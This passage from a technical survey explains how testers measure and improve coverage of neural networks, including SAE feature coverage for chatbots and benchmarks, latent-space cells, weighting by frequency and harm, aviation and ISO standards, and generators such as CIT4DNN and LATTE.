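Suppose a pharmacy wants to test a chatbot, and its SAE has only ten features. The tester considers eight of them relevant, sets the threshold at 1, and tries three prompts:

- A: "How much ibuprofen can I take in a day?"
- B: "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?"
- C: "According to the box, my son can have two tablets. Is that right?"

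| Feature | Relevant | A | B | C | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage | Yes | 4.2 | 0 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Drug interactions | Yes | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | Yes |
| Side effects | Yes | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Children | Yes | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Overdose | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Pregnancy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Allergies | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Spanish text | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| The word "According" | No | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | Not counted |
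| Question marks | No | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | Not counted |

The prompts cover four of the eight relevant features, or 50%. With a threshold of 0, prompt A would also cover "overdose", raising coverage to 62.5%. Each uncovered feature has a description, unlike an empty cell in a grid, so the tester can see that the suite needs a question about pregnancy. Adding prompts never lowers coverage if the SAE, threshold and list of relevant features stay fixed.

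### Finding missing features in training data

Li and colleagues built their version of feature coverage to choose training data rather than tests. They wanted to find what a small training set lacked and write texts to fill the gaps.

To select relevant features, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the ten passages that most strongly activated each feature. It summarised the passages and rated the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". They dropped only the features rated "No", then ran a larger collection of texts, the anchor set, through the model. A feature counts as missing if it is relevant and the anchor set activates it but the small training set doesn't. For detecting toxic messages, they found 214 missing features using an anchor set of 8,637 texts.

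Using the anchor set keeps features that never activate out of the count. But if the anchor set contains no questions about overdoses, a feature for overdoses won't be counted as missing, even if it is relevant.

A language model then wrote several texts from the description of each missing feature. For each feature, Li and colleagues gave the model one text that activated it strongly and one that activated it weakly, as examples for writing more. They kept only texts that activated the intended feature. These texts covered 81.8% of the 214 missing features, compared with 69.6% when the model worked from the description alone. These figures depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut coverage from 81.8% to 45.8%.

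Adding the new texts to the training data raised the score for detecting toxic messages from 39.0 to 62.6, on a scale where guessing scores about 7 and a perfect detector scores 100. The best of seven other methods reached 58.8 with the same number of texts. Across training sets, feature coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the toxicity detection score and 0.72 to 0.88 with scores on the other tasks. Covering more features helped more than writing extra texts for features already covered.

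These results don't show that feature coverage helps testers find failures. Li and colleagues measured how much a model improved after training on the texts, but a tester wants to know which texts a finished model gets wrong.

The method also tolerates errors in the relevance ratings that would matter more in testing, where the list of missing features itself must be right. When Li and colleagues deliberately flipped 20% of the ratings, the toxicity score fell by only about 3 points, but of all the features on the old and new lists, only two-thirds appeared on both. Human checkers confirmed 84% to 86% of the features that GPT-4o mini had selected as relevant, but they did not check the ones it had rejected, so we don't know how many relevant features it missed.

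### Why not count clusters?

A simpler approach is to group ordinary latent vectors into clusters and count the clusters that the texts reach. Li and colleagues argue that this only approximates feature coverage. They match each feature to the cluster that contains most of the texts activating it. A cluster can count as covered even if the texts don't activate some of its features. In the pharmacy example, questions about dosage and overdose might share a cluster, and prompt A would cover it without activating the overdose feature above the threshold.

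This is a weak proof because Li and colleagues define true coverage as feature coverage, which makes any other measure an approximation by definition. Someone who defined true coverage by clusters could call feature coverage the approximation.

Their experiment is more convincing. Texts written to fill gaps between clusters raised the toxicity score from 39.0 to 45.6, texts for randomly chosen features raised it to 50.6, and texts for missing relevant features raised it to 62.6. Targeting features clearly worked better than filling gaps between clusters, although the experiment covered a single task and again concerned training data.

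### How many prompts it takes

*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2026) measures how feature coverage grows with the number of prompts. The paper studies how to change a model's topic by adjusting its features, which requires enough prompts to learn what each feature responds to.

Coverage rose above 99% for several SAEs attached to a model's earliest layer. The paper gives the number of prompts as 2¹⁴, or about 8,000, but 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and 2¹³ is 8,192, so the number could be either. SAEs in deeper layers had lower coverage with similar numbers of prompts. Some of their features respond only to rare kinds of text, and others, known as dead features, may never activate.

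Coverage also depends on the size of the SAE. On GPT-2, coverage was 71.9% with an SAE of about 32,000 features and 39.1% with one of about 128,000, even though more features were active in the larger SAE (roughly 50,000 compared with 23,000). A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the tester also states the layer and the SAE.

Activating a feature once may not test it well either. Joshi and colleagues found a GPT-2 feature that responded to fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks. A single prompt about alimony would cover it and leave the other subjects untested. The researchers ignored features that activated on fewer than 20 prompts, because so few examples can't show what a feature responds to. For the same reason, a tester could require several different prompts per feature.

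### Gaps in existing benchmarks

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, came closer to measuring test coverage. They applied SAE features, which they call concepts, to the standard question sets that developers use to compare language models.

They average each concept's activation over the tokens of a question, then add up the averages over the benchmark to get a total $A_c$ for concept $c$. Its coverage score is that total divided by the mean total of all $K$ concepts:

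$$\mathrm{score}(c)=\frac{A_c}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}A_j}.$$

A score of 1 means the benchmark covers the concept as much as it covers the average one. Because the score is relative, it can fall when the benchmark grows. If "dosage" and "refunds" each have a total of 2, both score 1. Adding questions that raise the total for "refunds" to 6 cuts the score for "dosage" to 0.5, although the benchmark still contains every dosage question.

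A separate score measures how well the model does on each concept. It averages the model's marks, weighting each question by how strongly it activates the concept. If a concept has an activation of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, the score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

Bohacek and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to examine ten benchmarks and found 314 concepts (1%) missing from all ten. These included an assistant explaining its limitations, an assistant explaining why it needs more information, and regulatory compliance. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of all concepts. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a set of maths problems doesn't need to cover football. They found more worrying gaps when they looked for missing concepts that suited a benchmark's purpose. For example, AGI Eval, which tests reasoning, lacked a concept described as the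 need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence.

The model did well on concepts related to coding and poorly on ones related to dates, palindromes and politely refusing requests. A low score on a concept doesn't prove that the model is bad at it, because the concept may occur in harder questions.

The scores changed little when Bohacek and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the questions. So the results are fairly stable for one SAE, but this check doesn't show whether another SAE would reveal the same gaps.

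### Direct or indirect

Feature coverage is direct when the SAE uses the tested model's own latent vectors. The SAE is an additional model, but it receives only what the tested model has computed, so feature coverage, like other direct measures, can't detect a concept the tested model doesn't represent at all. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method.

The measure is indirect when both the latent vectors and the SAE come from another model. Bohacek and colleagues tried this by analysing Llama's results with the smaller Gemma 2 2B and its SAE. The two analyses found similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. For example, Llama's SAE had a concept for explaining how long something takes, while the closest match in Gemma's covered dates and numbers in general. This similarity is enough to suggest topics to test, but not to compare percentages.

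### How far to trust the features

Training the same SAE twice can produce quite different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs that keep the $K$ largest features, like the one Li and colleagues used, were less consistent than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

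The features that don't reappear may matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information the model needs for its predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A tester could train several SAEs and count only the features that recur. This would remove a lot of noise but might also remove a rare feature that matters for safety.

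Choosing the best SAE isn't a reliable solution, because nobody knows a language model's true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four similar SAE designs, each trained from three random starts. On several common quality measures, a different design ranked best for each start.

Even a stable feature may not have influenced the answer. A tester can check this by setting the feature to zero while the model runs and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the prompt activated the feature, but the test hasn't shown that the model used it. The model may still have used it, since another feature could have compensated for its removal.

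As with other coverage measures, a prompt counts toward coverage even if the model answers it incorrectly. If the tester records features only while the model reads the prompt, coverage leaves out everything the model computes while writing its reply. The tester can record features during the reply too, but should report them separately because the reply can change each time the model runs.

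## Deciding which region the tests should cover

Changing the denominator changes a coverage percentage even if the tests stay the same. In the traffic-sign example, the tests reached 10 of 16 cells. That result could be poor or nearly complete, depending on which cells the tests should reach and how much each one matters.

### Four denominators for the same tests

Suppose, as before, that only 12 of the 16 cells hold valid inputs. The training images reach 11 of these 12, including all 10 that the tests reach. The tester also has many recordings from cars in normal use. In these recordings, 92% of the signs fall in the 10 tested cells, 7.5% fall in an untested cell for glare, and 0.5% fall in a cell for heavy rain at night, which neither the tests nor the training images reach.

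| Denominator | Coverage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 10/16 = 62.5% | Whether an input in the cell can occur |
| Cells reached by training data | 10/11 = 90.9% | Conditions missing from the training data |
| Cells holding valid inputs | 10/12 = 83.3% | How often each condition occurs |
| Cells weighted by how often they occur in use | 92% | How much harm a failure would do |

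Counting all cells requires no knowledge of the operating domain, so two teams will get the same figure from the same grid. But no suite of valid tests can reach 100%, and the percentage alone doesn't show how close a suite is to the highest coverage that valid tests can reach.

The training data give a more realistic limit, and every developer has them. Ma and colleagues used them to set each neuron's range because a network's internal logic comes mostly from its training data. But this denominator excludes anything the training data lack. If the tester adds one photograph with glare, coverage rises to 100%, even though neither the training data nor the tests include a sign in heavy rain at night.

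The tests are an even worse basis for choosing the region. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) sets the limits of its feature space at the highest and lowest values in the test suite, so empty regions in that space show only what is missing relative to the other tests. The paper acknowledges that taking the limits from the operating domain instead would make the measure independent of the suite.

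The last row of the table uses the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. If $w_c$ is the share of inputs that fall in cell $c$, weighted coverage is

$$\mathrm{wcov}(T)=\frac{\sum_{c\ \text{reached by}\ T} w_c}{\sum_{c\in C} w_c}.$$

Impossible cells have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the result. A result of 92% means that 92% of the inputs encountered in use share a cell with at least one test.

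### Targets that valid inputs cannot reach

In *The Good and the Bad* (2022), Gannamaneni, Akila and colleagues at Fraunhofer and Bosch proved that valid inputs cannot always reach full neuron coverage. They trained a network with 28 neurons in three hidden layers on a task whose valid inputs they could define exactly. The network counts how many of four numbers are positive, and an input is valid only if all four are between −1 and 1. The network was right on 99.5% of 200,000 test inputs.

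They then used Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities or proves that none exist. For each neuron, they used it to search for an input that would make its output positive. When any four numbers were allowed as input, six inputs were enough to cover all 28 neurons. When only valid inputs were allowed, Z3 proved that some neurons in the second and third layers could never become active.

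Random testing would not have shown whether full coverage was possible. A hundred million random valid inputs reached the same maximum coverage as Z3, but without the proof, a tester could not have known whether more tests would increase it. A hundred million random inputs from a wider range also fell short of full coverage, even though six well-chosen inputs can achieve it.

In another run, the goal was to make every neuron both active and inactive at least once. Z3 returned ten inputs, seven of them invalid, although valid inputs would have worked for most of the neurons. On each of the seven, the network's loss (a measure of its error) was at least ten times the highest value in training. A team that insists on 100% coverage could easily spend its time on failures like these, which have little bearing on how the network performs in use.

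The network was tiny, and Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not scale to the networks used in computer vision. They also counted neurons rather than cells, but cells pose the same difficulty. A valid photograph proves that a cell can occur, but failing to find one, even after a long search, doesn't prove that it can't. A filter for unrealistic images doesn't help here, because it can be applied only to images the tester already has.

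Reporting a range is therefore more accurate. If the tester knows that 12 cells hold valid inputs and has no evidence about the other four, coverage lies between 62.5% and 83.3%.

### Using physics to rule out combinations

When the inputs are a few measured quantities, a tester can sometimes calculate which combinations matter. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots how to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. ODD stands for operational design domain, the usual engineering term for the operating domain. The paper divides the relative altitude into 100 intervals, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time until closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 combinations.

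They then removed encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time left. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. A vertical separation below 100 feet counts as a near collision. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is

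$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\ 100+\tfrac{3200}{60}\tau\right).$$

With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet, so an encounter with an aircraft 1,000 feet above needs no test. With about 26 seconds left, the limit reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the operating domain. The test region also excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart.

This left 76,416 combinations. The existing simulations, with 1.97 million recorded states, covered 6,455 of the original 192,000 (3.36%) but only 2,001 of the reduced set (2.62%). Stefani and colleagues considered more than two-thirds of the covered combinations irrelevant. Excluding irrelevant combinations lowered the coverage percentage, but it also gave a shorter and more useful list of missing tests.

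The altitude limit is a safe exclusion as long as the other aircraft flies level. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is more doubtful, because such encounters are ordinary and a faulty network could issue a climb advisory to a pilot who is safely descending below another aircraft. A tester should keep at least some of these encounters in the suite.

An earlier simplification affected the denominator far more. VerticalCAS also uses its own previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, but Stefani and colleagues gave each a single interval. At full detail there would be about 55.3 million combinations, of which 1.97 million states could cover at most 3.6%.

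### Weighting by frequency of use

Stefani and colleagues weight every remaining combination equally and acknowledge that this can direct effort towards improbable conditions. Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that tests also have to reflect how often each condition occurs.

His example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs according to that ratio.

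For a real operating domain, Wiesbrock starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and how they relate. For a railway, this includes types of track, signals and their states, weather, and vehicles on crossing roads. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, each with a probability. In an ontology of animals, for example, if three-sevenths of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 1/7.

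Track, signal and weather can combine in too many ways for anyone to write down a probability for each combination, so Wiesbrock specifies only how often each property occurs and how some properties depend on others. An algorithm then computes the probabilities of the combinations.

Wiesbrock also proposes that testers divide the domain finely enough that the network is likely to fail equally often throughout each class. If a classifier fails on 1% of signs in light rain and 20% in heavy rain, the class "rain" is too broad. The same rule makes sense for latent cells, although he admits that testers can hardly apply it systematically.

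*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking the probabilities from real-world data where they exist and from simulations where they don't. If neither is available, developers can use a physically reasonable assumption or expert knowledge. They should record which source they used.

A tester can estimate the weight of each latent cell without labels by encoding recordings from normal use and counting how many fall in each cell. This works well for common cells. But a condition that makes up 0.01% of inputs has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 independent recordings, and its estimated weight would then be zero.

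Like plain coverage, weighted coverage ignores how many tests each cell contains. To compare the proportions themselves, Stefani and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where $P_i$ is the target share of condition $i$ and $Q_i$ is its share in the data. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. They had found the more familiar chi-squared test unsuitable for very large datasets, in which tiny differences become statistically significant. With a million records, for example, a share of 50.2% where the target is 50% is enough for the test to reject the data.

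However, a safety tester does not always want a good match. Suppose 90% of signs in use appear by day and 10% at night. A suite with equal numbers of each has a divergence of 0.37, which their scale rates as poor. A suite with 990 day images and 10 night images has a divergence of 0.14, which it rates as good. The first suite is much better for finding failures at night, and the tester can still correct for its proportions when calculating accuracy.

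### Weighting by harm

The operational profile gives rare conditions little weight even if failures in them are deadly. In the traffic-sign example, the cell for heavy rain at night holds only 0.5% of inputs. Suppose a failure there does, on average, 100 times as much harm as one elsewhere. Multiplying each cell's frequency by its harm gives weights of 92 for the tested cells together, 7.5 for glare and 50 for heavy rain at night. Coverage is then 92/149.5, or 61.5%.

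The choice of weights also changes which test to add next:

| Test added | Weighted by frequency | Weighted by frequency and harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 61.5% |
| A sign in glare | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| A sign in heavy rain at night | 92.5% | 95.0% |

A team should record frequency and harm separately. It can measure frequency, which changes when the cars are sold in a rainier country. The factor of 100 is a judgement that others should be able to see and dispute. The team can also make certain cells compulsory, so that good coverage elsewhere cannot compensate for missing them.

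Harm can also affect the size of the cells. Stefani and colleagues' method for VerticalCAS allows narrower intervals where a quantity has more influence on safety, so more tests are required there, but they kept the intervals of each quantity equal in their case study.

Sampling tests according to the operational profile will not cover rare dangers either. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of missing a condition that makes up 0.01% of use. A team therefore needs separate tests for such conditions.

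### Comparing a described domain with latent cells

Engineers usually describe an operating domain in words and limits, such as "daylight or street lighting, no snow, roads up to 100 km/h". Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) observe that such descriptions are extremely hard to write for complex systems and are often incomplete. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) suggests refining the limits by collecting examples from inside and outside the domain.

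Latent cells can help to find what a description lacks, and the description can reveal what the cells hide. To compare them, the tester tags each image with its weather, lighting and road type, and lists the cells in which the images fall. Here is a small example with three conditions and three cells:

| Described condition | Number of tests | Cells the tests reach | Cells that recordings from use reach |
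|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 500 | A | A |
| Day, rain | 0 | None | A |
| Night, dry | 200 | B | B and C |

The tests cover two of the three conditions and two of the three cells, so coverage is 67% either way, but the gaps are different. The description shows that there are no tests in rain, which can't be seen from the cells because rainy and dry images share cell A. The description counts "night, dry" as covered because it has 200 tests, but the cells show that the tests miss some of the variation at night.

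The tester can then look at the recordings in cell C. If they all show signs reflecting the car's own headlights, "headlight reflection" belongs in the description. If they have nothing recognisable in common, the cell may be an artefact of the latent space. The shared cell A also needs checking, because in the tested network's own latent space, sharing a cell may mean either that the network rightly ignores rain or that rain hides something the network needs.

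Stefani and colleagues also regard coverage of the operating domain and coverage of the latent space as complementary. Their method covers only the operating domain, and they note that inputs with different meanings can be close together inside a network.

Simulation makes the comparison more systematic. Grau, Hagn and Syed Sha (2022), in *A Variational Deep Synthesis Approach for Perception Validation*, generate street scenes in which they can change one thing at a time, such as the time of day or a pedestrian's position. A tester could render one scene at twenty times of day and see when its latent vector moves to a new cell. They would also need some real photographs, because a network may place rendered images in different cells from photographs of similar scenes.

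### Describing driving scenes in sentences

Fixed categories such as weather and road type leave out much of what happens on a road. *Test-Time Coverage*, by Chang, Shen and colleagues, instead describes each driving scene in short sentences. Its method, NVIDIA's TTCov, chooses training data, but the descriptions could also serve as targets for tests.

An AI model first writes a caption for each video. One caption describes a car that has stopped for two pedestrians on a crossing. TTCov splits it into the sentences "ego car is stopped", "ego car yields to pedestrian" and "pedestrian crosses crosswalk" (the ego car is the one with the camera). It removes details such as colour, size and number, merges sentences with the same meaning, and counts how many videos each sentence describes. It then selects training videos one at a time so that their sentence frequencies match the target city's as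 closely as possible, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

For Pittsburgh, the first target city, the videos TTCov selected reached 54.4% coverage, compared with 20.4% for Coreset, a method that selects for variety in the training pool. TTCov's videos were also closer to the target in a latent space, where 732 of them lay within a set distance of a target video, compared with 42 of Coreset's. For Singapore, the third city, 47 of TTCov's videos and 19 of Coreset's were within that distance.

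TTCov could be expected to have a large advantage over Coreset, because it uses unlabelled videos from the target city and Coreset doesn't. The frequencies are also not a true operational profile, because the target videos came from Navhard, a benchmark of deliberately difficult scenes.

The main advantage for testers is that every gap has a readable description. They can act on "No test shows a school bus in front of the car" much more easily than on the number of an empty cell. However, the captions contain only what the captioning model detects, and removing details from them can discard important information. A traffic-sign classifier may work on large signs and fail on small ones, but TTCov's cleaned-up sentences would not distinguish between the two sizes.

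### What regulators and standards require

In provision DM-08 of its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to show that their test data span the entire operating domain and are complete and representative. Data are complete if they include the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if they follow the expected frequencies. According to Stefani and colleagues, DM-07-2 recommends statistical tests for representativeness, and LM-16 concerns coverage of pairs of operating conditions.

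EASA's guidance suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into multidimensional boxes to check how densely the data fill it, but EASA does not set a minimum percentage or say how finely to divide the domain. This method resembles counting latent cells, except that the axes are named quantities such as altitude and speed. Latent coverage could support an application to EASA, but it would not replace coverage of the operating domain.

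EASA has since begun to turn its approach into formal rules. Its first proposal, a notice on AI trustworthiness, gives detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to the various areas of aviation.

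ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, applies to AI systems in general. Testers following it choose their methods according to the system's risks, and it has separate clauses on common and specialist coverage measures. An earlier ISO guideline named several coverage measures for neural networks. iTeh Standards' summary of *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* lists them as neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. They measure coverage inside the tested network but do not divide its latent space into cells.

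ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals with the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their data and how developers verify them. The public summaries of the two current ISO documents do not mention latent-space coverage as a requirement.

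## Adding tests for uncovered regions

Once a tester knows which cells matter, they can cover an empty one by collecting real inputs that fall in it, or by choosing latent vectors inside it and using a generative model to turn them into new inputs.

### Collecting or generating

Collecting new test inputs is easy if the team already has unlabelled recordings. A program encodes them and picks out those that land in the empty cell, so people only have to label these. In the traffic-sign example, 7.5% of the signs in normal use fell in the untested cell for glare, so 1,000 recordings would contain about 75 from that cell. Rare conditions require far more recordings. If a condition makes up 0.01% of inputs, finding 30 examples takes about 300,000 recordings.

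A generator can produce 30 images in seconds, including scenes too dangerous to stage. However, the tested network usually has no decoder, so a tester using direct coverage has to generate images with another model, run them through the tested network and keep any that land in the empty cell. A generator is also unlikely to produce realistic examples of conditions missing from its training data, such as signs at night.

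Real inputs are better when the condition is common enough to find, or when the results will be used to decide whether to release the network. Generated inputs are better for exploring rare combinations. They can also guide the collection of real inputs, because decoding a few vectors from an empty cell may show the tester what to photograph.

### How CIT4DNN covers every combination

CIT4DNN generates a test suite that covers all the t-way combinations counted by Input Distribution Coverage. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, describe a procedure with five steps:

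1. Train a VAE and divide each informative latent coordinate into intervals of equal probability, usually 20.
2. Choose how common the inputs should be. Vectors at unusual distances from the origin are rare, so a range of distances selects a common or a rare region.
3. Build a list in which each row gives one interval for every coordinate. Every t-way combination that is possible at the chosen distances must appear in at least one row.
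4. Pick a random vector from the intervals in each row. If it lies at the wrong distance, a constraint solver finds one in the same intervals at the right distance.
5. Decode the vectors into images and run the tests.

Suppose two coordinates are each divided into four intervals at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and the tester wants vectors between 2.90 and 3.26 from the origin. One row specifies interval 2 of the first coordinate and interval 4 of the second. The program might pick (−0.3, 1.5), which is only 1.5 from the origin. The solver could replace it with (−0.2, 3.0), which is in the same two intervals and is 3.01 from the origin.

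The list doesn't depend on what the images show, so a team can reuse it for any VAE with the same number of coordinates. Swapping the columns gives another valid list, and so a new suite, with almost no extra work. To fill gaps in an existing suite, a tester could run only the rows that contain a missing combination.

The resulting suite has 100% coverage by construction, but this coverage is measured on the vectors that the program chose. The encoder may map a decoded image to a different cell from the one its vector came from, so the tester should encode the images again and count the cells they occupy.

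### What CIT4DNN found

To measure diversity, Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, which searches for handwritten digits with new combinations of human-chosen features, such as brightness and orientation. Although CIT4DNN ran for less than two minutes and DeepHyperion-CS for an hour, CIT4DNN's common and rare tests together filled more of the map of these features.

Random sampling from the VAE also reached full 3-way coverage of the common region, but needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests. In the rarest region, random sampling reached only 85% to 97% coverage in an hour, after generating between 543 million and 1.7 billion vectors. CIT4DNN covered that region completely in one to eight minutes.

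The number of failures also depended on the region. A failure means that two networks trained on the same data disagreed. Networks that predict angles counted as disagreeing only if their outputs had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range.

| Images | Failures in the common region | Failures in the rarest region |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
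| Clothes | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |
| House numbers | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) |
| Airport runways | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) |
| Simulated roads | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) |

Dola and colleagues conclude that failures become denser as inputs become rarer. This holds for four of the five datasets, but they measured realism only in the common region. They expect vectors too far from the centre to produce images that no longer resemble the training data, so some of the increase in failure density for digits could come from illegible images.

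### Methods that search for failures

CIT4DNN spreads its tests over the latent space whether or not they cause failures. Most other recent methods look for failures directly:

| Method | Aim | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| CIT4DNN | Cover every latent combination | Two networks disagree |
| Gradient search in a conditional VAE | Find difficult images of a chosen class | The network gives a different class |
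| RILaST | Find dangerous driving and flying scenarios | The simulated vehicle breaks a safety limit |
| Latent truncation | Make images near decision boundaries more realistic | The network's answer is wrong on an image that people accept |
| LATTE | Find many failures close to real images | The network's answer changes, or two networks disagree |

**Gradient search.** A conditional VAE takes a class label as an extra input, so a tester can ask for a stop sign and vary only the latent vector. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, start from a random vector and calculate which change in each coordinate would increase the classifier's loss. They add up small changes of this kind in a vector $\delta$:

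$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+0.05\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L),\,-0.5,\,0.5\big).$$

After 20 rounds, no coordinate has moved more than 0.5 from its starting value. The method needs the tested network's gradients, so it doesn't work through an ordinary remote interface.

About 76% of the generated traffic signs caused failures, compared with 8% of signs decoded from random vectors. On a more accurate classifier, the figures were 44% and 2%. Failure rates varied by class, from 2.6% for "no entry" to 99.9% for "bicycles crossing".

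To see whether the failures could reveal a fault, Speth and colleagues trained another classifier with wrong labels on images that had bright surroundings. They then clustered the latent vectors of its failures for one type of sign. One cluster of 385 tests lay 0.41 from a reference point for bright images, while every cluster from the original classifier was more than 1.09 away. This is good evidence that latent vectors can help trace failures to a shared cause. But Speth and colleagues chose a fault the VAE could represent, and they acknowledge that the method can't find failures involving conditions absent from the training data. They couldn't apply it to a dataset of 100 varied classes because the VAE's images were too blurred.

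**RILaST.** In *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Humeniuk and Khomh (2025) generate whole scenarios for a simulator. A vector of 19 numbers describes the obstacles around a drone, and one of 17 describes a road for a self-driving car. They train a VAE on scenarios found challenging using an approximate score that is quick to compute, then run an evolutionary search in its latent space. The search decodes each latent vector into a scenario, simulates it, and combines and alters the latent vectors that came closest to causing a failure.

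RILaST found 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as the methods it was compared with. Its failures are also easy to define. The drone fails if it comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, and the car fails if more than 85% of it leaves its lane. A tester still has to check that each scenario is passable. If the only way through is a gap 2 metres wide, no drone can stay 1.5 metres from both sides. Because the VAE was trained mainly on difficult scenarios, covering its latent space would not mean covering the operating domain.

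**Latent truncation.** Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull latent vectors towards their average $\bar w$ to make the images more realistic:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w).$$

If the average is (0, 0) and $\psi$ is 0.6, scaling toward the average changes the vector (2, −1) to (1.2, −0.6). This scaling was applied to Mimicry, a test generator that mixes the latent vectors of two classes to find images near a decision boundary.

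Without truncation, people accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digits as valid examples of their class. With $\psi=0.6$ they accepted 20 of 25, but a measure of the visual distance between images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. With stronger truncation, at $\psi=0.5$, they accepted 17 of 25, though the difference from 20 could easily be due to chance. An adaptive version, which lowers $\psi$ only as far as each image needs, produced 15 valid failures from 161 starting vectors, compared with 20 from 455 at the fixed setting of 0.6.

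Truncation can make gaps harder to fill because it moves vectors towards the centre of the space, while many empty cells are near the edge. A truncated vector may therefore end up outside the cell the tester wanted to reach.

**LATTE**, the method in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, starts from a seed, which is a real image that the network classifies correctly. It encodes the seed and an anchor, which is an image from another class, and moves the seed's vector 30% of the way towards the anchor's. It then replaces the result with the nearest entries in the VAE's codebook and decodes them into a new image. Using many anchors produces many variations of one seed.

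LATTE's comparison with SINVAD and Mimicry used 100 seeds and the same number of tests for each method. SINVAD also searches a VAE's latent space for images near decision boundaries. The table shows one network for each dataset:

| Network and images | Measure | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, handwritten digits | Failures | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| | Seed coverage | 32% | 99% | 100% |
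| | Seconds | 11.8 | 38.3 | 8.7 |
| VGG16, small photographs | Failures | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| | Seed coverage | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| | Seconds | 13.5 | 41.8 | 9.6 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Failures | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
| | Seed coverage | 42% | 98% | 100% |
| | Seconds | 72.3 | 198.4 | 51.3 |

LATTE found the most failures in the least time, and its images stayed closest to their seeds in DINOv2's latent space. The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ranking. It is unclear whether the failure counts are per seed or for all seeds together, and the paper reports 2,875 failures for the LeNet-5 digit classifier in one place and more than 4,300 in another.

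"Seed coverage" in this table is the share of seeds that led to at least one failure. It does not measure how many latent regions the tests reach. If all 100 seeds were daylight photographs in 3 of 16 cells, seed coverage could be 100% even if every generated test stayed in those cells. It is also easy to reach 100%, since each seed gets 10,000 attempts.

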